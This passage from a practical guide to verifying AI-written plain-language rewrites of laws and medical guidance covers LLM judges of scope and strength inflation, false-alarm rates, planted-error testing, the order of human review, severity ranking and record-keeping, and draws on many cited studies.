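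The measured rate of added claims can depend as much on the judge as on the text. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), replacing Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge of the same answers raised the rate from 0.25 to 0.56 for answers that Haiku had written and from 0.26 to 0.41 for answers by a Llama model. An office that changed its judge between two batches of leaflets could wrongly conclude that the rate of added claims in its rewrites had doubled.

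Ready-made scores can be too strict for plain-language work. In the same study, all 20 answers scored below the maximum on RAGAS, a standard faithfulness score, including five that the author considered clean. RAGAS counted advice and simple arithmetic as unsupported, though good leaflets often contain both.

Two checkers with similar accuracy can also flag different sentences. *Verify with Caution* (2025) compared its two best checkers, whose balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracy on supported text and on unsupported text) averaged 77.4 and 76.2 percent. On 5 of 14 datasets, fewer than half of the items that either one flagged were flagged by both. Using two checkers may therefore catch more errors, but it also adds false alarms.

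Giving the judge a register of limits should help if the register is complete. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested a similar aid, a record of whether each cited clause was still current. The researchers deleted half the links in the record and measured how often models caught the faults those links would have revealed. Five of six models caught fewer of these faults with the damaged record than with no record, and one caught 7 percent instead of 41. The figures come from at most nine clauses per model, but they are a reason to run the judge both with and without the register.

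### Fourteen models and their quotations

*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from Johns Hopkins University, has the most detailed count of widened claims among these studies. Fourteen models answered 222 clinical questions from four US guidelines, which covered heart disease prevention, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. GPT-4o mini wrote three questions for each of 74 subsections. One asked for a fact, one described a patient, and one asked how to discuss the subject with a patient. Every model received the same guideline sections and had to write two or three short sentences, with a short word-for-word quotation after each claim.

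Ordinary software checked that the quotations appeared in the guideline. A judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then received only the question, the claim and its quotations. It decided whether the quotations supported the claim fully, partly or not at all, or contradicted it, and the researchers took the majority of three runs. If the support fell short, the judge also had to choose one reason:

- Unsupported addition: the claim makes a point that the quotation doesn't contain.
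- Strength inflation: the claim raises the strength or certainty of the quotation, as when "may consider" becomes "should" or a hedge disappears.
- Scope inflation: the quotation states a narrower group or eligibility condition, and the claim loosens or drops it.
- Causal upgrade: the claim turns an association into a cause.

The table shows the results for claims with at least one accurate quotation. The last two columns count scope inflation in the same claims when GPT-5 mini or Grok 4.3 was the judge.

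| Model | Claims | Fully supported | Strength inflation | Scope inflation | Scope, GPT-5 mini as judge | Scope, Grok 4.3 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 207 | 36% | 6 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 563 | 79% | 18 | 11 | 19 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 418 | 62% | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 527 | 77% | 14 | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 195 | 44% | 15 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 621 | 38% | 17 | 5 | 8 | 1 |
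| Claude Opus 5 | 645 | 38% | 40 | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 511 | 60% | 20 | 11 | 17 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 522 | 74% | 13 | 8 | 12 | 7 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 348 | 38% | 18 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 653 | 40% | 26 | 8 | 12 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 580 | 67% | 37 | 12 | 25 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 612 | 74% | 33 | 9 | 17 | 15 |
| Kimi K3 | 647 | 34% | 29 | 11 | 11 | 6 |
| All | 7,049 | 55% | 293 | 115 | 166 | 71 |

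The main judge flagged scope inflation in 1.6 percent of claims, strength inflation in 4.2 percent and unsupported additions in 39 percent.

A claim can be true even when its quotation doesn't fully support it. For example, Claude Opus 5 advised one patient to start aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy, but the passage it quoted recommended aspirin without giving the week. The added detail narrows the advice. When a model searched the guideline sections for details missing from the quotations, it found support for 316 of the 345 Opus 5 claims it examined.

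Two of the researchers labelled 70 pairs of claims and quotations without seeing the judge's verdicts. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.86 and 0.81 with the judge, and 0.85 with each other. Both accepted all 30 claims that the judge had called fully supported. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because if one in ten of the judge's "fully supported" verdicts were wrong, a sample of 30 would still contain no errors about 4 percent of the time.

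These checks covered whether a claim was supported, not why it fell short, so they don't show how often a person would agree that a claim had widened its scope. The three judges' totals for that label varied widely (71, 115 and 166), which suggests that it is hard to apply.

### Why the scope counts are a floor

The judge could count scope inflation only if the quotation stated the narrower group, and the model being tested chose the quotation. Suppose a guideline recommends a drug for adults with diabetes, but the model quotes only "the drug is recommended" and writes that the drug is recommended for adults. The quotation doesn't mention diabetes, so the judge can't record scope inflation and would label "for adults" an unsupported addition. If the claim named no group, the judge would probably accept it in full.

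Other parts of the definition also lower the count. Replacing "people with diabetes" with "people with obesity" brings in new patients, but it counts as an addition because it swaps the condition. Losing a dose or treatment period doesn't count as widening either, because the definition covers only populations and eligibility. The judge was also given only the 7,049 claims, out of 8,033, that had an accurate quotation. If the judge labelled the 115 claims correctly, that figure is a minimum for widened claims of all kinds, but the other judges' totals leave some doubt about those labels.

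The count can't be used to estimate a rate for rewriting. Zhang and colleagues told the judge not to penalise a claim for leaving out a condition that the question already supplied, but a leaflet has no question to supply its conditions. A two-sentence answer also selects a few points from a guideline, and the study didn't measure what each answer left out.

The quotation format could still help someone check a rewrite. The rewriting model could attach the source's words to every sentence, ordinary software could confirm that the quotations are exact, and a person could compare each sentence with its quotation. The instruction should ask for the words that state who, when and on what condition. When Zhang and colleagues asked for quotations that supported every point in a claim, rather than short quotations, the share of fully supported claims rose by 11.3 percentage points on average.

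### Splitting text into single claims

Long claims are harder to support in full. The quotations fully supported 59 percent of Opus 5's claims under 25 words, but only 28 percent of those with 35 words or more. Many checkers therefore split a text into claims and judge them separately, but the splitting can remove a condition from a claim.

Enguehard and colleagues built a system that splits an answer about a contract into single points, labels each one correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and then adds any missing points. Most of the team work for Robin AI, a legal technology company, and the rest for Amazon Web Services. In one of their examples, customers have 45 days to pay an invoice unless the order form sets other terms. The system split this into a 45-day deadline, labelled correct, and a remark that the order form may contain different terms, labelled irrelevant.

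The system counted an exception to a deadline as irrelevant. The answer had two correct points, one irrelevant point and one missing point, for an F1 of 0.67. Removing the exception would raise F1 to 0.80, unless the system then listed it as missing.

Splitting does help reviewers agree on correctness. When two lawyers judged points that the system had already separated, their agreement rose from 0.77 to 0.88. Their agreement on relevance barely changed, from 0.53 to 0.54. Of the system's 212 labelling errors, 34 occurred because it and the lawyers split answers differently.

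When software splits a sentence into single claims for a rewrite check, it can lose a condition. For example, it might split "Eligible employees can take leave until the child's first birthday" into "Employees can take leave" and "Leave ends on the first birthday". If the sentence comes from a faithful rewrite, the check will raise a false alarm, because the source limits leave to eligible employees. If it comes from the source, the check will miss a rewrite that did drop "eligible", because the claims from both texts will read "Employees can take leave". Each claim should repeat every condition that applies to it, even if the result is clumsy: "An eligible employee can take leave for a new child until the child's first birthday."

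### How many flags are real

A judge that catches most changes of meaning can still give a reviewer many false alarms, because most clauses in a rewrite are usually fine. Suppose a rewrite changed the meaning of 18 of the 153 clauses in a set of leaflets, figures taken from the NHS medicines study, which had 153 subsections and 18 changes of meaning. If a judge catches 85 percent of the changed clauses and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others, it will flag about 15 changed clauses and 14 unchanged ones, so nearly half of its flags will be false alarms.

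| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed clauses | 18 × 0.85 = 15.3 | 2.7 | 18 |
| Unchanged clauses | 135 × 0.10 = 13.5 | 121.5 | 135 |
| Total | 28.8 | 124.2 | 153 |

The reviewer gets about 29 flags, 15 of them real and 14 false, and the judge misses about 3 changed clauses. Reading 29 clauses instead of 153 saves a lot of time. But if the reviewer reads only those, the 3 missed changes are published, and any of them could lead someone to believe she has a right she lacks.

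Overall accuracy would hide most of this. The judge classifies 137 of the 153 clauses correctly (89 percent), but a program that passed every clause would classify 135 correctly (88 percent). Enguehard and colleagues had the same problem with real data. On the company's own contracts, their system's accuracy on correctness was 95 percent, but its correlation with the lawyers' scores was only 0.26. More than 90 percent of the answers were typically correct, so a judge that approved them all would also have had high accuracy.

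The result also depends on how many clauses have changed. If only 3 of the 153 had changed, the same judge would raise 2 or 3 true flags and 15 false ones, and a reviewer might soon stop taking the flags seriously.

The assumed 85 percent may be too high. Fox and colleagues' best single prompt flagged 37 percent of faulty notes and 6 percent of intact ones. At those rates, the judge would find about 7 of the 18 changes and raise about 8 false alarms.

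### What published tests have planted

Measuring what share of errors a method catches requires knowing where the errors are, and the simplest way to know is to plant them. Published tests have mostly planted errors other than lost conditions. Fox and colleagues removed whole facts, and Enguehard and colleagues wrote 20 wrong or partly wrong answers by hand because the model they were testing had made too few mistakes in one of their datasets.

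In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) built a set of financial passages full of nearly identical names and similar figures, then looked for errors in models' summaries. Their detectors don't check the source. One of them, semantic entropy, groups a model's ten responses to the same prompt by meaning and calculates −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of responses in each group. The value is 0 if all ten fall into one group. A high value means that the responses vary, which may be a sign of guessing.

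That happened with 99 percent of the prompts that had produced faulty summaries. For GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy scored 0.49 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the best of 13 methods reached 0.75. Semantic entropy would likewise miss the error if a model dropped "eligible" from all ten versions of a leaflet. It might miss the error even if only three versions dropped the word, because the grouping relied on a similarity score. Anyone checking a rewrite has the source, so there's little reason to depend on a detector that doesn't use it.

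*FACTWASH* set out to detect scope expansion, among other changes, but its test material contained only two relevant cases, and the paper does not report what share of scope expansions were detected. It also found no outside dataset with labels for changes to time limits.

### Testing a judge on local documents

An office can run its own test in a few days. It takes rewrites that a person has compared with the source and found faithful, then makes copies that each contain one change. The examples below start from a faithful leaflet about family leave.

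| Change | Faithful text | Altered copy | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop eligibility | "Eligible employees can take leave" | "Employees can take leave" | Flag |
| Change "and" to "or" | "12 months' service and 1,250 hours" | "12 months' service or 1,250 hours" | Flag |
| Drop a time limit | "until the first birthday" | Nothing | Flag |
| Drop an exception | "in one block, unless we agree otherwise" | "in one block" | Flag (too narrow) |
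| Raise the force | "We may ask for a certificate" | "You must provide a certificate" | Flag |
| Harmless synonym | "husband or wife" | "spouse" | Pass |
| Harmless reordering | Hours, then length of service | Length of service, then hours | Pass |

The test includes harmless changes because a judge that flags every edit would catch all the planted errors and still be useless. It should also include the unaltered rewrites.

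1. Mix the altered and unaltered texts, and run each one in a separate session so that the judge can't compare the copies.
2. Use the same prompt, model, definitions and register as in real work.
3. Count a catch only if the judge names the right limit. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) points out that most tests of such checkers score only a yes-or-no verdict, so a judge can get credit for flagging the right text for the wrong reason.
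4. Work out the catch rate for each kind of change separately. A judge that finds every altered number and no altered "and" could have a respectable average.
5. Work out how often the judge flags the harmless changes and the unaltered texts.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of a judge's catch rate. If the judge catches 17 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 85 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 62 to 97 percent. If it catches 85 of 100, the interval runs from about 76 to 91 percent.

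Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones, because each is a single change in an otherwise faithful text. A real rewrite can drop a condition while also rewording the rest of the sentence. The fine-tuned model that Wastl and colleagues tested on Swiss government pages did well on artificial differences but almost completely failed on real ones. The office should therefore add every real scope error its reviewers or readers find to the test set, along with any original verdict from the judge.

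## Human review and the decision to publish

Even a well-tested judge only flags clauses that may be wrong. A person still has to decide whether each one is wrong and whether to publish the leaflet, and people miss changes of scope too. The pharmacists' checks of GPT-4's revisions to the NHS medicines guidelines give a rough idea of how many changes people miss.

### How much one expert catches

Three pharmacists independently reviewed the same 153 subsections, and Jones and colleagues report how many of the three flagged each problem. The last two columns are calculated from those counts.

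| Problem | Flagged by one | By two | By all three | Total | Found by the average reader | Found by the average pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 14 | 8 | 8 | 30 | 60% | 84% |
| Change of meaning | 16 | 2 | 0 | 18 | 37% | 70% |
| Addition | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 38% | 71% |

Of the 30 omissions the three pharmacists flagged, 14 were flagged by one pharmacist, 8 by two and 8 by all three. That makes 14 + (2 × 8) + (3 × 8) = 54 flags, so each pharmacist found an average of 18 omissions, or 60 percent. A pair would find all 16 omissions that two or three pharmacists flagged and, on average, two thirds of the 14 that only one flagged.

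These percentages are upper bounds if every flag was right, because the totals leave out any problem that all three pharmacists missed. The 37 percent for changes of meaning is also close to the minimum. The average pharmacist can't score below 33 percent, because a subsection enters the table only if at least one of the three flagged it.

A stricter measure excludes each pharmacist's own findings. When one pharmacist flagged an omission, each of the other two had a 59 percent chance of flagging the same subsection, compared with 10 percent for a change of meaning.

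But some of the flags that only one pharmacist raised may be false alarms. Jones and colleagues don't describe anyone settling the disagreements, and some flags were matters of judgement, such as whether new wording made a side effect sound probable. If half of the 14 omission flags raised by only one pharmacist were wrong, the average reader found 68 percent of the real omissions, not 60 percent.

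False alarms can't explain all the disagreement, because at least one expert failed to record a real error as a change of meaning. GPT-4 wrongly changed "hypotension" to "hypertension", but the three experts never all flagged the same change of meaning.

Jones and colleagues report high agreement, with coefficients (Gwet's AC, where 1 is perfect) of 0.87 for omissions and 0.92 for changes of meaning, even though 36 of the 55 problems (65 percent) were each noticed by only one reader. These results are consistent because the coefficient also counts agreement that a subsection is fine, and no pharmacist saw a change of meaning in 135 of the 153 subsections. The team chose this coefficient because it copes with lopsided data. Fleiss' kappa, which deducts much more for chance agreement in such data, is about 0.54 for omissions and 0.06 for changes of meaning when calculated from the same counts.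 If an office measures agreement of 0.92 between its reviewers, that mostly reflects agreement about the sound passages.

### Caseworkers with a chatbot

The pharmacists had both the source and the rewrite in front of them, but a busy reviewer may read only the rewrite and check the source when something seems odd. A study of benefits advice suggests that this can have bad results.

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP. A control group of 31 answered unaided. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had prepared the suggestions in advance, so they could assign each person a chatbot with one of ten levels of accuracy, from 53 to 100 percent.

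On the whole, the suggestions helped. Unaided caseworkers got 49 percent of the questions right, compared with 57 percent for those with the least accurate chatbots (53 to 73 percent) and 76 percent for those with the most accurate (96 to 100 percent). The harm appears in the 35 questions for which the researchers had a plausible wrong suggestion:

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
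|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 18.5% |

When the chatbot suggested a wrong answer, caseworkers did slightly worse than if they had guessed. Their scores fell furthest on the easy questions, most of which they could answer on their own, though there were only four of these. The correlation between the chatbot's accuracy and the caseworkers' estimates of it was 0.04, so they could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. Years of experience made little difference to their scores.

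A reviewer who opens the rewrite first reads a confident answer before working out her own. If someone asked a personnel officer whether a person hired last month can take family leave, she would probably say no. But she might still approve the sentence "Employees can take 12 weeks of leave", which includes that person.

The experiment didn't test whether the order of reading matters, since no group answered before seeing the suggestion. The researchers also asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, so a reviewer with the statute open should do better.

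A wrong suggestion can still mislead reviewers who have the evidence in view. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent, and that of very experienced ones from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. The review identified no studies that directly tested whether fluent text makes this bias toward the suggestion more likely.

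Reviewing a rewrite is more like editing a draft than reading a mammogram. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, who gave 20 primary care physicians 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of them with errors. Epocrates reports that between 13 and 15 of the physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors, and Medical Economics reports that all but one "sent" at least one reply with an error.

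Human review is still useful. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. People can also trust software too little. Even when every suggestion was correct, the caseworkers got only 65 percent of the hard questions right, so a general warning to distrust the software could lead reviewers to dismiss good flags.

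### An order for the review

The steps below are meant to make reviewers form their own view before they see anyone else's. None of these studies tested the whole sequence.

1. The first reader starts with the source, checks the register of limits and writes down an answer to each boundary case. Only then does she open the rewrite.
2. The second reader works alone and starts with the rewrite. He answers the same cases from it, then compares it with the source.
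3. Each fills in a checklist of change types without seeing the other's.
4. Both then see the automated flags. They may add findings but not delete any.
5. A third person settles every finding with the source open.

The caseworker experiment gives some reason to read the source before the rewrite, but research on translation suggests the opposite. In *Translation Revision*, Ipsen and Dam (2016) recorded nine people as they revised a translation. Everyone with a high error detection score had started with the translation, and those who started with the source text had the lowest scores.

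Nine people are too few to settle the question. Revisers of translations also look for clumsy or garbled sentences, which they can see without the source, while finding a lost condition requires it. Still, the result may have the same cause as the problem with boundary cases, where someone who knows the law reads its conditions into the rewrite. Written answers and a second reader who starts from the other text both guard against this to some extent.

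Comparison is also slow. *Empirical studies of revision* points out that a reviser who compares two texts has twice as much to read and needs time to consider whether their meanings match.

In the pharmacists' data, adding a second independent reader raised the share of known omissions found from 60 to 84 percent, and the share of changes of meaning found from 37 to 70 percent. An office that can't afford two readers for everything could have the second read only the passages about eligibility, doses and deadlines.

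One reader's flag should be enough to send a clause to the third person, who will then have some false alarms to dismiss. Requiring at least two of the three pharmacists to agree would have discarded 14 of the 30 omissions and 16 of the 18 changes of meaning.

The table of change types near the start of this reference can serve as a checklist. A checklist helps because omissions are hard to notice. *For the record* explains that the reader has to recognise what is absent. A row with the question "Does the source have an exception, and where is it now?" prompts the reader to look for the exception.

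None of these studies compared reviews with and without a checklist, so there is no direct evidence on whether one helps. The pharmacists had a simple checklist, with three kinds of change to look for in nine named sections, and they still disagreed about most problems. More specific questions might help, but a tired reader can tick a box without checking the text. The checklist should therefore require the reader to copy the relevant words from both texts into each row. It also needs a row for anything the other rows don't cover.

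What reviewers expect to find may matter as much as the list. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a test in which an AI reviewer checked drafts, 30 percent of which had defects. When it was told that only 3 percent did, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft. The test involved one model and no people, but it is a reason not to tell reviewers that the rewrites are usually fine. An office could also plant a few errors in the drafts reviewers check, and remove them before publication.

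A reviewer who sees the automated flags before her first reading may check the flagged clauses and skim the rest, which is where the errors the judge missed are. Holding the flags back until after that reading takes more time, because she has to return to clauses she has already read.

A model can still mislead readers who have formed their own view first. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians made a diagnosis, saw a model's answer and then diagnosed the case again. When the model's answer was biased, their second attempts often stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the model's reasoning didn't help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, likewise reports that explanations don't consistently reduce over-reliance and can increase trust in wrong advice. In the fourth step, readers therefore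 can't delete their earlier findings, and the software should show only its flags, with no green tick on the clauses it passed.

The flags are still useful, preferably from more than one system. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71 and all the AI reviewers together caught 93, though Litvak didn't measure false alarms. The seven errors they all missed were deletions, so readers should spend most of their own effort looking for missing text.

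### Ranking findings by consequence

Two readers and a judge can produce a long list of problems, and reviewers should deal with a missing exception before minor complaints about tone. *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) proposes rules for deciding which statements in a legal answer matter. The rules are a research proposal for evaluating legal AI and have no legal force, but they suit leaflets well.

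A statement is consequential if whether it is true would plausibly affect what someone does, such as which deadline they work to, which right they claim or whether they get professional help. For a text aimed at the public, the test is whether a reasonable lay reader might act differently because of the statement. A sentence about who qualifies for a benefit is consequential by this test, but a remark that deadlines vary and readers should check local rules usually isn't.

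Taranukhin and Shwartz then sort claims by risk. Low-risk claims give background unlikely to change anyone's actions, and medium-risk claims may affect planning or paperwork. High-risk claims include those about deadlines, eligibility, loss of housing, immigration status and steps that can't be reversed.

By these definitions, nearly every limit in the leave law is high risk because it concerns eligibility or a deadline. To rank the findings, a reviewer needs to ask who would act wrongly, whether anyone would stop them in time, and whether they could undo the result. The table runs from most to least urgent.

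| Finding | Who would act wrongly | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|
| "mg/mL" becomes "mg" | A nurse preparing an injection | Not once the patient has had it |
| "Eligible employees" becomes "employees" | A recent hire who stays away from work | Only if the employer takes her back |
| The employee's own illness is missing | Someone who resigns before chemotherapy | Only if the employer agrees |
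| The 12-month limit is missing | The parent of a 14-month-old who applies for leave | Yes, if the employer refuses before she makes plans |
| "12 workweeks" becomes "12 weeks" | Nobody who takes whole weeks | Nothing to undo |

The order of findings depends on local practice. If an employer approves all leave in advance, the recent hire will probably learn of the mistake before she misses a day of work. Nobody would correct the mistake for the person with cancer, because she never applies. Errors that narrow a right can therefore deserve a higher rank than a reviewer might first give them.

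Clinical teams can use a similar scale. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians rated each error in AI-written notes from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do a patient if nobody corrected it.

The worst finding should determine a passage's rating. Narayanan and Singh (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, apply this rule to contract clauses, which they score from 1 (ready to use) to 5 (highly litigious) on nine qualities. A clause with eight scores of 1 and one of 5 would average 1.4, but they rate it 5. They call for expert review of any clause rated 3 or above. A panel of models produced their scores and people checked about a tenth of them, so the reasoning behind the rule supports it better than their results do.

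The rule works better when applied to each passage separately, because applying it to a whole manual would let one bad sentence hold up 40 sound pages. When two findings are equally severe, the one that affects more readers comes first.

### Correct, restore or withhold

Correcting the rewrite is the right choice when the reviewers agree on what the source means and can state the lost limit in plain words. Someone then has to rerun the boundary cases, because a correction can go too far, as the added warning about kidney disease did.

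If every plain version changes the scope, or reviewers can't agree on whether it does, they should restore the original wording. For example, they could keep "serious health condition" and put an explanation and an example next to it. This makes the text harder to read, but readers are more likely to ask about a phrase they don't understand than about a simple one they have unknowingly misunderstood.

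It is right to withhold a passage when nobody can establish what the rule is, for instance because a definition is missing or two sources conflict. It is also right when a severe error cannot be safely fixed before the publication date. Under Taranukhin and Shwartz's scoring, if an answer to a high-risk question presents an unsupported deadline or eligibility rule as settled, it gets no credit for how it handled the request.

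They also mark down a blanket refusal when a narrower answer would have been accurate. In their main example, someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether she has 30 days to appeal. The ordinary limit is 30 days, but it is 60 when a federal agency is a party. A leaflet with only the 30-day rule could lead her to give up on day 31, and one that left out appeals wouldn't help her either. The best version gives both periods and says when each applies. An office should likewise withhold only the doubtful passage, publish the rest and tell readers whom to ask about what is missing.

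Comparing what the two readers found gives an estimate of how many problems they both missed, which can help decide whether a draft is worth repairing. Suppose the first reader finds six real problems, the second finds five, and three are the same. The second reader caught half of the first reader's six. If she also caught half of all the problems, there are about ten in total. Together the readers found eight, so about two remain. The estimated total is *ab* / *c*, where *a* and *b are the numbers each reader found and *c* is the number both found. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

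The estimate is crude, because problems that are easy for everyone to spot make it too low and false alarms make it too high. The pharmacists flagged only 18 subsections for changes of meaning, but their average figures would imply about 67, and that estimate depends on only two subsections that more than one person flagged. Still, if two readers each find several serious problems and almost none of them are the same, the draft probably contains more, and rewriting it from the source is safer than patching it.

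### What to record

The pharmacists' lone flags are hard to interpret because nobody reported which ones were right. An office can avoid that problem by recording:

- the version and date of the source, with the definitions and amendments the readers used;
- the model, the prompt and the draft;
- the words of the source and of the rewrite for each finding, and whether the change widened or narrowed the scope;
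- who or what found it, and whether that was before or after the automated flags appeared;
- who could act wrongly because of it, and how serious that would be;
- the decision, the reason for it and the name of the person who made it.

Taranukhin and Shwartz propose a similar record for each legal answer, which also notes whether the source supports each claim directly, partly, not at all, or only for a different place or date. A widened rule is usually labeled "partly", because the source supports a narrower version. They estimate that a first pass takes 10 to 20 minutes per question in a narrow field, and that legal review of a difficult question adds 20 to 40 minutes. The figures come from a small pilot with answers the researchers wrote themselves, so a long leaflet could take much longer.

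The record should also include dismissed flags. If a member of the public later reports an error, the office can then check whether a reader or the software had flagged it and why someone dismissed the flag. It should then correct the page, date the correction and try to reach people who may have relied on the old wording.
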